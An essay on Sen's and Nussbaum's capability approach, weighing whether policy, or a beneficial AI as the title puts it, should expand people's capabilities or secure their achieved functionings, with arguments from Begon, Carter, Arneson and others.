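# Capabilities or achieved functionings: which should a beneficial AI promote?

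## What functionings and capabilities are

The capability approach is a framework in political philosophy and welfare economics for judging how well people's lives are going. It considers their functionings, which are what they actually do and are, and their capabilities, which are what they have a real chance to do and be, whereas older approaches consider income or happiness. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in the 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Anyone who accepts the framework still has to choose between functionings and capabilities, because a policy that raises one can leave the other unchanged or lower it.

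Sen's best-known illustration compares two people who have not eaten. One is a woman fasting for religious or political reasons. The other is a man starving because he has no money for food and nobody gives him any. A doctor might find them equally undernourished and give them the same score on a scale of nourishment. But the woman could have eaten, and she can stop fasting tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* lists the case among the concerns behind Sen's work: it matters that people have valuable options, whether or not they take them up. The score is also a poor guide for anyone who wants to help. Delivering food would solve the man's problem but do nothing for the woman, who already had food. Feeding both by tube would raise both scores but override the woman's decision.

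### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is a state or activity that a person achieves, such as being well nourished, being literate, travelling or voting. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has the right to vote, and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Another lives close to a polling station but risks violence if she votes. Neither has the capability to vote, because a capability requires having all the necessary means and facing no decisive obstacle. Someone who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

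The vocabulary has changed, which confuses people who go back to the early papers. Ingrid Robeyns (2014) explains in *Functionings and capabilities* that Sen at first described each person as having a single "capability", meaning everything open to her taken together. Nussbaum and most later writers speak of many capabilities, one for each functioning, and call the whole the "capability set". When participants at a 2010 conference pressed Sen on the difference, he replied, as Robeyns remembers it, that sometimes one has to go with the flow.

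On the definitions that Robeyns defends, calling something a functioning or a capability doesn't imply that it is good. Being depressed is a functioning, and so is belonging to a criminal network. Many writers instead define functionings as the doings and beings that people have reason to value. Robeyns (2017), in *Core Ideas and the Framework*, objects that this definition combines the decision to judge lives by functionings with the decision about which functionings are good. She cites Nussbaum's example of the capability to rape, which a society can in effect grant by never punishing rapists, and which no society should protect. So "expand capabilities" always means expanding some capabilities and restricting others.

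Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how much functioning a person gets out of a resource. A bicycle, the usual example, helps some people get around more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these conditions into personal ones (whether she can cycle and is fit enough), social ones (whether local norms let women ride) and environmental ones (whether there are decent roads). Pregnancy is a personal factor for food, since a pregnant woman needs more of it than other women to be equally well nourished. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen 1987) takes a social example from Adam Smith, who noticed that appearing in public without shame requires more expensive clothes in some societies than in others.

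Sen does not judge people's lives by their resources, mainly because of conversion factors. Two people with identical bicycles can differ greatly in how well they get about. He does not judge by happiness either, because people adapt. A disabled man may come to terms with his condition and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of his happiness may barely reflect that he cannot move about freely. A preference that has shrunk to fit a person's few options is called an adaptive preference.

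Many conversion factors can be changed. A person who cannot walk is far more mobile where she has a right to a wheelchair and the buses have ramps. Help can therefore be a new resource, a new skill or a change in the surroundings, and a resource alone, such as a bicycle, may be the least useful of these.

### Sen's notation

Sen put these ideas into symbols in his book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Let xᵢ stand for the bundle of goods that person i has. A function c turns the goods into their characteristics, which are the same whoever owns them: a bicycle provides transport, and rice provides calories. A second function, fᵢ, describes one way in which person i can use those characteristics. The result is a list of her functionings:

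bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

The list bᵢ is a vector with one entry for how mobile she is, another for how well nourished she is, and so on. Personal conversion factors enter through fᵢ, which has a subscript because it differs from person to person.

Most people could use their goods in several ways and could have acquired different goods. Write Fᵢ for all the ways of using goods that are open to her, and Xᵢ for all the bundles she could obtain. Her capability set is then

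Qᵢ(Xᵢ) = { bᵢ : bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) for some fᵢ in Fᵢ and some xᵢ in Xᵢ }

A person's capability set Qᵢ contains every combination of functionings she could achieve, given the bundles of goods within her reach and the ways she could use them. It resembles the budget set in economics, which contains every bundle of goods a consumer can afford, except that its members are combinations of doings and beings. The vector b represents the combination she actually achieves. The woman who fasts and the man who starves have the same low entry for nourishment in b, but only her capability set also contains vectors with a high entry for nourishment.

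To rank vectors, Sen adds a valuation function vᵢ, which assigns each vector a number. He treats the vector as the "primary specification" of a person's well-being and derives the number from it, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on well being* (2011). Some comparisons need no numbers. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) points out that if one life has more of some valued functioning than another and no less of any, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Rough agreement on weights allows more pairs to be ranked. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four must still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. The totals are 2.5 against 2 on the first person's weights and 2.2 against 1.4 on the last person's. Other pairs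 stay unranked, which Sen does not consider a great failure.

Sen thinks the weights can come from either the person's own considered judgement or the standards her society shares, depending on the purpose of the comparison. Her own judgement is not the same as her happiness or her desires, because she can consistently value something that she has learnt to be happy without.

Comparing whole capability sets is harder, and counting the options in each is not enough, because options differ in importance. A tenth brand of washing powder and a vote in a democratic election each add one option. Eliminating malaria from a district adds none, since nobody there can then choose to live with malaria, but Sen holds that it enlarges people's capability because the lives open to them are better.

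Goods, functionings and happiness are also less distinct than the notation suggests. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, the development scholar David Clark reports a survey of how ordinary South Africans think of a good life, and concludes that the three overlap more than Sen implies. Being happy is itself a functioning on most accounts, and heating a house is almost the same as buying fuel.

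### Why sets matter and single options do not

A poor single parent with few qualifications lives in a country with little public support. She could take a job that would pay for the family's food, but its hours and commute would keep her away most of the day. She could also stay at home and give her children the care they need. An official who checks her opportunities one at a time will find that she is able to work and that she is able to care for her children. But no combination in her capability set lets her do both well. Robeyns uses the case to argue that we should always ask which combinations are open to a person. Counting opportunities separately can also mislead someone who wants to help. Affordable childcare would add nothing to the official's list, even though it would let the parent hold a job and still see that her children are well cared for, which is the combination she most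 needs.

A person's capability set can also depend on other people's choices. Robeyns takes this point from the economist Kaushik Basu and gives the example of a family that can afford higher education for only one child. The youngest has the capability to go to university only if none of the older children has gone. Each child seems to have the opportunity when considered alone, but only one of them can go.

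### Well-being and agency

People want things besides their own good. Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, treats persons from two perspectives and holds that neither can absorb the other. Well-being concerns how the person's own life goes for her. Agency concerns the goals she has, whatever they are. Each can appear as an achievement or as a freedom, which makes four things to look at. Suppose a woman goes on hunger strike to get a friend out of prison:

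| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being** | How her own life is going: she is weak and ill | What she could have for herself: there is food in the house |
| **Agency** | How far she has reached her goals: the government releases her friend | Her real chance to pursue them: the police let her protest in public |

A helper who cares only about the top left cell will try to end the strike, and one who cares about the bottom row may bring her water and call the newspapers. Functionings and capabilities, as most writers use the words, describe only the top row of Sen's table, so choosing between them doesn't settle whether benefiting a person means doing her good or advancing her aims.

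Within the top row, Sen also distinguishes well-being from the narrower idea of standard of living, which depends only on the life a person herself leads. A mother's misery at her son's illness lowers her well-being but not her standard of living. Many social statistics are meant to measure standard of living.

### Three questions about what matters

People debating functionings and capabilities often conflate three questions that can have different answers: what makes a person's life go well, what an observer should measure, and what a government or an AI system should aim at.

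In the Cambridge lectures on the standard of living, Sen observes that a measure that captured everything relevant would be complicated, so a practical one has to leave things out. Opportunities are hard to observe, because most of the lives a person could have led never happen. So even someone who believes that freedom is what matters may do better to measure achievements. Sen did so himself. He compared South Africa in 1984, with a national product of $2,340 a head and a life expectancy of 54 years, with Sri Lanka, with $360 and 70 years, and treated the life expectancies as evidence about the freedom to live long. Sen concedes that life expectancy records an achievement, but argues that nearly everyone who has the option of living longer takes it. The same argument would fail for church attendance or marriage, which many people who have the option decline.

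A good measure can still be a bad target for an agent to pursue. Across a country, average nourishment is a fair sign of whether people can get food, since few people are fasting at any one time. But an agency told to maximise average nourishment would have a reason to force-feed those few. The average is informative only as long as nobody is trying to raise it in that way.

The target can also differ from what makes a life good. According to the philosopher David Crocker's *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities* (2008), Nussbaum's early work described a flourishing human life in some detail but held governments responsible only for giving citizens the capability to live it, leaving them free to choose a life that did not flourish. She defined the good life by functionings but made capability the state's target. Conversely, a person who values freedom above everything may still want a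 functioning as the target, such as every child being in school, because adults who never learnt to read have fewer lives to choose from.

There are four main positions on what a beneficial AI should promote. The one most closely associated with Sen and Nussbaum is to expand people's capabilities, meaning what they can do and be, and let them decide how to use them. Its defenders want to avoid paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice for her own good because one distrusts her judgement.

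Others think policy should secure functionings, so a policy succeeds only when people are actually fed, healthy and educated. They hold that a person's life consists of what she does and is, and that an opportunity does little for her if it never leads to a functioning.

A third proposal is to count functionings together with the choice behind them. Fasting, which is going without food that one could have eaten, is then a different functioning from starving, so the woman who fasts no longer gets the same score as the man who starves.

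The last position is to secure functionings against risk, so that people can expect to keep what they have without exceptional danger to it or to other parts of their lives. On this view, a labourer who can feed his family only by taking work that may well cripple him is still badly off, even though he is nourished today.

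## The case for expanding capabilities

Expanding a person's capabilities means putting a good life within her reach and letting her choose whether to live it. Nussbaum (1988), in *Nature, Function, and Capability*, finds the idea in Aristotle's political writings, where the lawgiver's job is to give citizens the conditions for choosing and living a good life. Aristotle criticised Phaleas, who wanted to divide property equally, for not asking what people would be able to do with it. On Nussbaum's reading, Aristotle also didn't want the lawgiver to make anyone live well, though she admits he is not consistent about this.

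Sen's *Development as Freedom* gives two reasons for judging a country's development by its people's freedom. The evaluative reason is that a society has progressed if its people are freer. The practical reason is that development depends on what people freely do, and that one kind of freedom tends to strengthen others. For example, a woman who learns to read can also follow an election and check a contract.

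The evaluative reason for expanding capabilities is that freedom is valuable as an end, while the practical reason is that it is a means to other ends. One way to tell which view someone holds is to ask about a consumer who loses every option except the one she would have picked anyway. Standard economic theory counts her as just as well off as before. Sen replies in his 1987 lecture on freedom of choice that she is clearly less free, and that whether the loss matters to her is a separate question.

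A benefactor with perfect foresight would know which home, job and friends each person would choose, so he could supply those and remove the alternatives. Defenders of capabilities have four main arguments, and not all of them count against him.

### Four arguments for leaving the choice open

People reasonably want different lives. A celibate monk gives up sexual satisfaction for a spiritual life he values more, and an official who tried to raise everyone's functionings would have to count him as a failure. In *Capabilities for All?*, Jessica Begon (2017) uses the monk as a case that Nussbaum's theory handles well, because he has the opportunity, he declines it, and nobody has wronged him. The argument assumes that there are many good ways to live and that a helper should not favour some over others, but not that freedom is valuable in itself. The benefactor with perfect foresight would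 give the monk his monastery and his neighbour a happy marriage, and neither would have grounds for complaint under this argument. It is therefore a strong objection to giving everyone the same life, but a much weaker one to giving each person a life that suits them.

Another argument appeals to respect. An adult has the standing to decide how she lives, and someone who overrides her for her own good, because he distrusts her judgement, denies her that standing. A helper who aims at a functioning will have to override her, or at least pressure her, whenever she turns it down. He should therefore aim at a capability, which she can choose not to use. Sen's distinction in the Dewey Lectures between well-being and agency gives a related reason, since a helper who looks only at her well-being will miss her other goals.

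Sen's example of Natasha, in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), shows what respect adds. Natasha would like to go out, and someone forces her to go out. She gets what she wanted but loses what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom. If her captor instead forced her to stay home and polish other people's shoes, she would also lose the opportunity aspect, because she couldn't do what she wanted. The benefactor with perfect foresight treats people as the captor treats Natasha when he forces her to go out. Respect rules this out unless people have asked him to decide for them. Respect need not imply that having options makes people's lives go better, only that the decision is theirs.

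Respect for people's decisions is a stronger argument against forcing them than for helping them. A man who can't afford food may starve even though nobody overrides his decisions. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that if it matters that people can lead the lives they would choose, then what they can actually do must matter, as well as whether others interfere.

Some defenders go further and hold that choosing is part of living well, so the same activity adds more to a person's life if she could have done something else. Sen traces the importance of free choice to Aristotle and also finds it in Marx's picture of a society where someone can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and write criticism after dinner without having to become a hunter, a fisherman or a critic. This argument does depend on freedom being valuable in itself. On this view, the benefactor is at fault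 for making people's lives worse, since they have good jobs and good friends but chose neither. The argument also gives a reason to provide options that people will decline, though it is hard to say how much each extra option is worth.

Anyone who holds this view will find it hard to stay neutral between ways of living. A nun who has vowed obedience may deny that making her own decisions would improve her life. A government that widens her options because it believes choosing is part of the good life rejects her view. Begon avoids this conflict by valuing autonomy only as a means for people to pursue whatever they think good, including a life with few further choices. This doesn't contradict the nun, but it gives up the claim that choosing itself makes a life better.

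The last argument concerns responsibility. If people owe each other a fair chance and not a particular result, then a person who has had that chance can be held responsible for what she did with it. The political philosopher John Rawls applies this reasoning to what he calls primary goods, such as income, basic liberties and the choice of an occupation, which he supposes any rational person wants. In his view, once everyone has a fair share of these goods, each person is responsible for how she uses hers. Sen objects that, because of conversion factors, equal shares may not give people equal chances. Someone with a high metabolic rate may go hungry on the same income as her neighbour, however carefully she shops, and it would be unfair to blame her for it.

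So a person's capabilities are a better guide than her income to what she can fairly be held responsible for. This argument works only if her options are real and fair, but it doesn't depend on freedom being valuable in itself. The benefactor fails here too, because people who never chose have nothing to be held responsible for. What others still owe someone who squanders fair options is a separate question.

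Someone can accept the capability approach without accepting these arguments. Nussbaum thinks all versions of the approach share five principles, including a focus on choice rather than achievement. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robeyns considers only two of the five essential, treating each person as an end and accepting that there are many values. On her view, someone could use all of Sen's terms and still want policy to secure functionings.

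### An open list or ten entitlements

None of the four arguments shows which capabilities to expand. Sen thinks that weighting them is "inescapably evaluational", and he declines to write a definitive list. In *Inequality Reexamined*, he leaves each group to choose its own list through reasoning and public debate. A district planning clinics and a ministry comparing schools can then use different lists, and both can revise their lists.

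Nussbaum names ten central capabilities. In Begon's summary of *Creating Capabilities* (2011), they are opportunities for:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum holds that a government owes every citizen each of the ten capabilities up to a threshold, so it can't make up for neglecting people's bodily safety by building them better parks. She first drew up her list by asking what a life must contain for us to count it as human. She now presents it as a list that people with different religions and philosophies could accept for political purposes only, each for their own reasons. Rawls called such an agreement an overlapping consensus. Nussbaum does not claim that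 it exists yet, but she expects people to value literacy or free speech once they have experienced them.

A fixed list of capabilities, such as Nussbaum's, protects people whom a local debate would ignore. If the men of a village do all the talking, they may never mention girls' schooling. Sen could reply that a debate without the women was not public reasoning. That is fair, but it implies that everyone must first be able to speak freely, understand the issues and get a hearing. Those are capabilities too, and public reasoning depends on them whether or not the village votes for them. Sen and Nussbaum therefore differ less than they seem to, because Sen also has to commit to some capabilities in advance, as rules of the debate.

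### Whether a list can be neutral

Nussbaum wants to avoid "being dictatorial about the good", and nobody has to use a capability. But choosing which capabilities a government will pay for already ranks some ways of living above others. Nussbaum was open about this in her early work, where she criticised Rawls's list of primary goods for assuming too little about the human good, and argued that a government cannot tell whether wealth is helping people without an account of what wealth is for.

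Begon describes the Humourless Warrior, a character invented by the philosophers Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell. He has no capacity for humour and likes to use force on people. His taxes help pay for other people's play, which he thinks is worthless, while nobody pays for his fighting. Eric Nelson, another critic, points out that someone who thinks sex is sinful may have to help pay for a stranger's Viagra.

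Nussbaum can answer much of this. The Warrior may dislike laughter and still see that it matters in most people's lives. A Christian Scientist who refuses blood transfusions can agree that health is important. People often pay for things they don't want themselves, such as other people's schools, without accepting that their own lives are worse.

Ian Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, thinks that capability theorists waver between capabilities and functionings. They emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, but return to functionings to avoid fetishism, which here means prizing opportunities and forgetting what they are for. Nussbaum's exceptions, where she would secure a functioning such as health directly, are the obvious sign of this, and Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, argues that a capability theory can hardly avoid some of them. But Carter's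 objection would stand even if she dropped every exception, because she would still offer people specific capabilities, and to choose those she needs a list of functionings that she has judged valuable.

Carter proposes instead that we value freedom "non-specifically", meaning that having options matters regardless of what they are options to do. In practice, he would give people cash where possible. For example, a person who cannot walk would receive enough money for an operation, which she could spend on the surgery or on something she wants more. Carter claims that only this view avoids paternalism entirely, and that it is compatible with the capability approach.

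He is right that offering the operation and refusing the cash expresses a judgement about what matters. But that judgement may not be paternalistic, because taxpayers can refuse to buy her a violin without distrusting her ability to run her own life. They may think that her inability to walk gives her a claim on them and that her love of music does not. Similarly, T. M. Scanlon describes a man who would rather have help building a temple than be decently fed. His neighbours can offer food and decline to help with the temple without thinking him foolish. They are not neutral, since they rank some claims above others, but they leave him free to use his own means as he likes.

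Cash also has a practical weakness, because individuals cannot use it to change some conversion factors. A person who cannot walk can buy a wheelchair but not a ramp on every bus.

### Control over domains of life

Begon agrees that Nussbaum's list is not neutral enough, but she wants to change what its items mean. Her main cases are people who cannot perform a listed functioning and don't think their lives are worse for it. Nussbaum includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity. The monk can have that opportunity and decline it, but an asexual person, who feels no sexual desire, may be unable to achieve the functioning, in which case she lacks the capability too. Nussbaum also makes imagining another person's situation part of affiliation, and some autistic people find this hard.

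These cases threaten the overlapping consensus in a way that the Warrior does not, because he only has to agree that play matters to others. The asexual person has to agree that a dignified life requires the opportunity for something she cannot do, even though she thinks her own life is dignified. Nussbaum must either remove the item, which would fail the many people for whom sex is central, or leave the dissenters out of the agreement.

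Offering a treatment would not solve the problem, even if one existed and were optional. Begon objects to the reason for offering it, which is that a dignified life requires the chance to function in this way. Begon thinks that offering it for this reason would be what Nussbaum calls "expressive subordination", publicly ranking some people beneath others. A government can give a better reason. For example, it can tell an atheist that it protects worship because worship is part of some reasonable ways of living, without telling him that every good life needs the opportunity for it.

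Begon therefore proposes that people agree on which domains of life everyone should have control over, and leave open what anyone should do within them.

| Domain | Opportunity to perform a functioning | Control over the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexuality** | A chance of sexual satisfaction | Choosing one's own sexual life, or none, in a society that recognises asexuality |
| **The senses** | Being able to hear, for instance with a cochlear implant | An implant for those who want one, but also interpreters and teaching in a suitable medium |
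| **Bodily health** | A chance to meet a fixed standard of health | The means to reach the bodily state one prefers, even if others think it unhealthy |

Control in this sense is more than freedom from interference. It gives a deaf person who prefers to sign a claim to an interpreter, whereas a policy aimed only at hearing might offer her nothing but the implant. Control does not, however, include a claim to Carter's cash. Begon would offer a patient several kinds of healthcare, but not the equivalent money to spend on a Stradivarius.

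One objection is that nobody can pick out the important domains without first deciding which functionings matter. Begon partly concedes this, saying that control over one's sexual life is important because the things people might do with it are important. She replies that a domain contains many functionings, that none of them has to be valuable in every life, and that people with varied experience should help to revise its contents. This answers the asexual person's complaint. It doesn't make the list neutral between domains, and Begon doesn't claim that it does. The Warrior may get some public support for boxing, as recreation with willing opponents, but Begon doubts that people would ever agree on a domain for aggression.

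Control includes the power to make choices that most people find appalling. Begon would let a consenting adult have a healthy limb removed or undergo genital cutting, though she would not allow the cutting that adults now force on girls. She considers it a merit of her view that it allows such choices. Nussbaum would ban genital cutting even for adults who ask for it, because it permanently removes a major capability.

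Permanence can't be the whole reason, since having a child also closes off some options for good and nobody proposes to ban it. Nussbaum has to add that the capability lost in cutting is especially important, and its importance comes from the functioning it makes possible. Her case for a ban therefore uses the value of a functioning to justify limiting what a woman may choose. Someone who favours capabilities mainly out of respect for people's decisions would find the ban much harder to defend.

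## The case for securing achieved functionings

A person's capability set contains many lives she could lead, but she leads only one of them. Someone who wants to help her may therefore care about how that life goes, and about the others only so far as they affect it. On this view, a policy that gives people every chance to be healthy has not succeeded if they are ill anyway.

The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in 2000 for focusing on functionings instead of capabilities. G. A. Cohen, also a philosopher, wanted to count both, because it matters that people do live well, not only that they can. Most parents think this way about their children. A mother who hears that her son could make friends at his new school but has made none will not conclude that he is having a good year. She may decide to leave him alone, but that choice about how to act doesn't change her opinion of how his year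 is going.

### Arneson's argument

The philosopher who has argued most fully for outcomes began by defending opportunities. In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected equality of welfare, where welfare means how well a person's life goes for her, in favour of equality of resources. Richard Arneson, in *Description of Research*, a summary of his own work, recalls noticing that Dworkin's contrast combined two questions. One is whether justice is about opportunities or outcomes, and the other is whether to measure them in resources or in welfare. Taken separately, they give four possible views:

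| | Measured in resources | Measured in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Opportunity** | A fair initial share of resources, to use as one chooses (Dworkin) | A fair chance of a good life (Arneson in 1989) |
| **Outcome** | A fair share of resources later on too, however one used the first share | A good life, with the good fairly distributed between people (Arneson since the late 1990s) |

Sen's capabilities are opportunities to achieve functionings. Arneson (1989) argued for equal opportunity for welfare, but he gave it up after the economist Marc Fleurbaey convinced him that it was too harsh on people who waste their opportunities. He now thinks that justice is concerned with outcomes, not with "any sort of opportunities, capabilities, resources, or freedoms".

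His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. What people fundamentally owe one another is to promote each other's well-being.
2. If providing opportunities mattered in itself, we would still have to provide them when they would do no good.
3. But suppose we knew for certain that some valuable opportunities would do no good for a person or for anyone else. We would then have no duty to provide them.
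4. So opportunities matter because of the good they do, and justice is ultimately concerned with that good.

Arneson says that many of his writings assume the first step, so someone who thinks people owe each other both respect and well-being can reject the argument there. The third step is the most important. If a council could build a library in a village but knew that nobody would ever go in or take comfort in its being there, it is hard to see why the council should build it.

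An option can also harm the person who has it. A man who is sure to take a loan at ruinous interest is probably better off if nobody offers it. Arneson's view implies that a policy has failed if it gives people more options but makes their lives worse, unless it benefits others enough to make up for it.

In practice, nobody is certain that an option will do no good. A real council can't know who will want to read, so it has a reason to build the library even if it expects few visitors. Under Arneson's argument, governments can therefore still provide many options. He could even agree that officials who know little about people's lives should aim at capabilities, as long as their reason is that people's lives will go better.

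The third step also has a weakness. Someone who thinks having options is itself good for a person will say the imagined case is impossible, since the library does the villagers some good just by being open to them. If "no good" rules out this benefit too, she can agree that the council has no duty to build, without giving up her view. If it doesn't, she will say the duty remains. So the example can't refute her, but it can help undecided readers work out what they think, because anyone who sees no loss when the council scraps the plan probably doesn't value unused options for their own sake.

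### Which outcomes, and for whom

To apply the argument, Arneson needs an account of a good life. He used to think welfare was the satisfaction of the preferences a person would keep if she were fully informed and thought about them critically. He now favours an objective list of things that are good for anyone who has them, whatever she wants, such as enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, love and friendship. In Sen's terms, these are all functionings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* counts Arneson's work from 2000, the year of his essay "Perfectionism and Politics", among the theories that identify perfectionism with realising such a list.

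A view that cares about outcomes can consider how well-being is distributed as well as how much there is in total. Arneson is a prioritarian: he gives more weight to a benefit the worse off the recipient would otherwise be over her whole life. He gives no formula, but the square root can illustrate the idea. If we value each life at the square root of its well-being, raising someone from 4 to 9 adds one unit of value (from 2 to 3), and so does raising someone from 16 to 25 (from 4 to 5). The better-off person has to gain nine points of well-being to match the worse-off person's five. Arneson also gives extra weight to benefits for people who are more deserving.

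Arneson (2010), in *Two cheers for capabilities*, asks which standard would best suit a broadly egalitarian theory, meaning one that tries to improve the quality of life of people who are badly off, sometimes even when this lowers total well-being. Such a theory needs a way to tell who is worse off, and comparing capability sets could pick out the wrong people. A lonely and depressed heir may have more lives open to him than a contented postman, but if the aim is to improve people's quality of life, the heir is the one who needs help. A capability theorist could answer that depression removes many of his options. That is often true, but it would be odd to have to establish it before saying that he is badly off.

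Arneson's 2006 essay "Distributive Justice and Basic Capability Equality: 'Good Enough' Is Not Good Enough" argues that Nussbaum's version of the capability approach tends to put guaranteeing everyone the capability for a good-enough level of each essential functioning above all other goals. Egalitarians would then have to focus almost entirely on people below the thresholds. Suppose a government can bring about either a tiny improvement for one person just below a threshold or a large one for thousands of people just above it. A strict threshold favours the one person. A prioritarian would usually choose the thousands, because prioritarians consider the size of the gain as well as how badly off people are. The objection is to thresholds rather than capabilities, so it also applies to the goal of bringing everyone up to a fixed level of actual health.

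### Equal options and different lives

The disagreement is clearest when two policies give people the same options but lead to different lives. Arneson's *Real freedom and distributive justice* (1998) opens with a society that might seem perfectly just. Its members are equally free to live in any way they might choose, and its institutions make that freedom as great as possible. Arneson asks what, if anything, is wrong with this picture. He still believed in equal opportunity for welfare at the time, so he was asking whether freedom is the right thing to compare, not whether outcomes are. But two societies could both fit his description even if most people flourished in one and were miserable in the other.

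Suppose two districts each offer a free flu vaccination to 1,000 elderly residents. The first sends a letter with a number to call to book an appointment. The second sends a letter with an appointment already booked and a number to call to cancel it. Residents of both districts are free to accept or decline the vaccine, and either choice takes at most a short phone call. Say 500 people get vaccinated in the first district and 700 in the second, and fewer people in the second fall seriously ill that winter.

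Arneson would favour the second letter. Someone who cared only about capabilities, and thought residents of both districts had the same ones, would have no reason to prefer it. That is hard to accept, because the second letter keeps people out of hospital and takes nothing away from anyone.

A capability theorist has two good responses. She can deny that the options were equal, because ringing a busy surgery is difficult for someone who is deaf or confused. This will be true of some residents, but probably not of all 200 who account for the difference, many of whom never got round to ringing. Or she can say that when two policies give people equal options, we should choose the one that leads to better lives. This sensible reply concedes that functionings matter in their own right and not just as evidence of what people could do.

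The vaccination case therefore shows that functionings matter, but it leaves open whether options matter too. To show that they don't, we need a case where a policy adds options and makes someone's life worse. The ruinous loan isn't a clean example, because the borrower will soon have less money and so fewer options, and a capability theorist can object to the loan on those grounds.

Suppose instead that a retired man plays chess with friends at a club every evening, mainly because he has nothing else to do. Then the council pays for cable television in his building. He starts watching it every night, though he doesn't enjoy it much, and sees his friends less. The club stays open and its members would welcome him back, so he has every option he had before, plus television. On Arneson's list, he has lost friendship, achievement and some enjoyment. If the same happened to most of his neighbours,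 the outcome view implies that the council did not benefit them.

Many people would agree with that and still think the council has no right to cut off the man's television. These judgements are compatible, because whether the council benefited him is a separate question from whether it may now interfere. Respect for his decisions bears mainly on interference, so it gives the council a reason to leave his television alone but not a reason to count the television as a success.

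### Unequal outcomes as evidence

In "Defending Equality of Outcome" (2004), the political theorist Anne Phillips treats unequal outcomes between groups as evidence that the groups did not have equal opportunities. Her argument is aimed at people who think that caring about opportunity lets them ignore outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes equality of opportunity as opposed to caste but not to hierarchy itself. Some positions can be better than others, as long as birth does not decide who gets them. It is hard to tell from one person's position whether this condition holds. If a man wins a seat in parliament, he may have been the better candidate. But suppose men win 80 of the 100 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the chance of 20 or fewer women winning would be less than one in a billion. Luck and individual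 quirks mostly cancel out in large groups, so something must be giving men an advantage or leading fewer women to stand.

Low numbers alone don't show whether people lack an opportunity or choose not to take it. Very few Quakers join the army, but nobody concludes that recruiters are turning them away, because pacifism is part of their religion. If women choose to stand for parliament less often than men, that difference in choice also needs explaining. If the reason is that women do most of the childcare and the sittings last until midnight, the difference is itself a sign of unequal opportunity. Quakers can state and defend their reason for staying out of the army. Unless someone can point to a comparable reason for women to stay out of parliament, it is reasonable to presume that something is in their way.

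Phillips and Arneson use outcomes for different purposes. Someone who agrees with Phillips can hold that only opportunity ultimately matters, and look at outcomes because opportunity is hard to observe. Arneson thinks that outcomes themselves ultimately matter, for individuals as well as groups. If every woman in the country truly had the same chance as every man and 80 seats still went to men, the split would have been misleading evidence of unequal opportunity, and Phillips would have no remaining complaint about opportunity. Arneson would still want to know whether the women's lives were going well. He doesn't think that anyone has a basic moral right to political power, so the number of seats would matter to him only through its effects on people's lives.

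### Freedom as one of the goods in a life

A natural objection to Arneson is that freedom is itself part of a good life. If so, anyone who cares about how lives go must also care about freedom, and the contrast between outcomes and opportunities is much less sharp. In *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being*, Peter Vallentyne calls it "not an implausible view" that the quality of a person's life depends partly on her opportunities. He sets this view aside because it is about well-being, and his question is what justice should distribute. He answers that it should distribute opportunities. In his example, Diligent and Indolent start adult life with the same capabilities. Diligent works hard to develop hers and Indolent doesn't bother, so years later Diligent has much better ones. Vallentyne thinks Indolent has no claim to compensation.

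Arneson could consistently add freedom to his objective list of the goods in a life. He would then have to say that the retired man gained something when the cable television arrived, even if the man lost more. He could also object that the benefactor with perfect foresight leaves people nothing to choose. Without freedom on the list, he can say little against that benefactor except that no real official knows enough to be one.

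Arneson rejects the capability approach's central claim that the freedom to achieve well-being is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "of primary moral importance". He supports wide individual freedom and civil liberties, but denies that they have strict priority over promoting well-being and distributing it fairly. If freedom is one item on a list of goods, a government may trade some of it for a large enough gain in friendship or health.

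In her doctoral thesis, Begon argues that a focus on autonomy need not come at the expense of well-being. If she is right, the two approaches will usually recommend the same policies, because people who control the important parts of their lives tend to do well. Arneson can agree wherever the facts support this. He and Begon would still disagree about exceptions, such as the retired man, and about why control matters when it benefits people.

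### Who decides which functionings count

Somebody has to decide which functionings a policy should secure. Arneson admits that he has no settled method. He says that how to choose the items on his list without being arbitrary is "a big question", and that how to weigh them against each other is another.

Capability theorists have the same problem, since they must decide which capabilities are worth funding. But a mistake does more damage when the target is a functioning. If Nussbaum is wrong to think that everyone needs opportunities for play, someone with no interest in play pays a little more tax and ignores the playing fields. If a government makes sure he plays, he loses free time he would rather spend on something else. This is a good reason to be more cautious about which functionings to secure than about which opportunities to offer.

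One cautious approach is to secure only basic functionings. Vallentyne considers three tests of what is basic: what most adults of the species regularly do, what people need to survive and avoid poverty, and what a good human life requires. He rejects all three as principles of justice, because any functioning can affect the quality of someone's life in some circumstances. For example, singing beautifully can greatly improve a life, even though it isn't necessary for a good one. He also points out that a theory that ignores bad functionings, such as being in pain, leaves out much of what goes wrong in people's lives.

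A threshold doesn't justify leaving anything out either. Even if justice requires only that each person's capabilities be good enough overall, we can't tell whether someone's are good enough until we have counted everything that contributes to their value. Vallentyne makes this argument about capabilities, but it applies equally well to functionings. He accepts that governments need a short list, even though basic principles don't, and thinks governments should focus on what is most important and easiest to assess.

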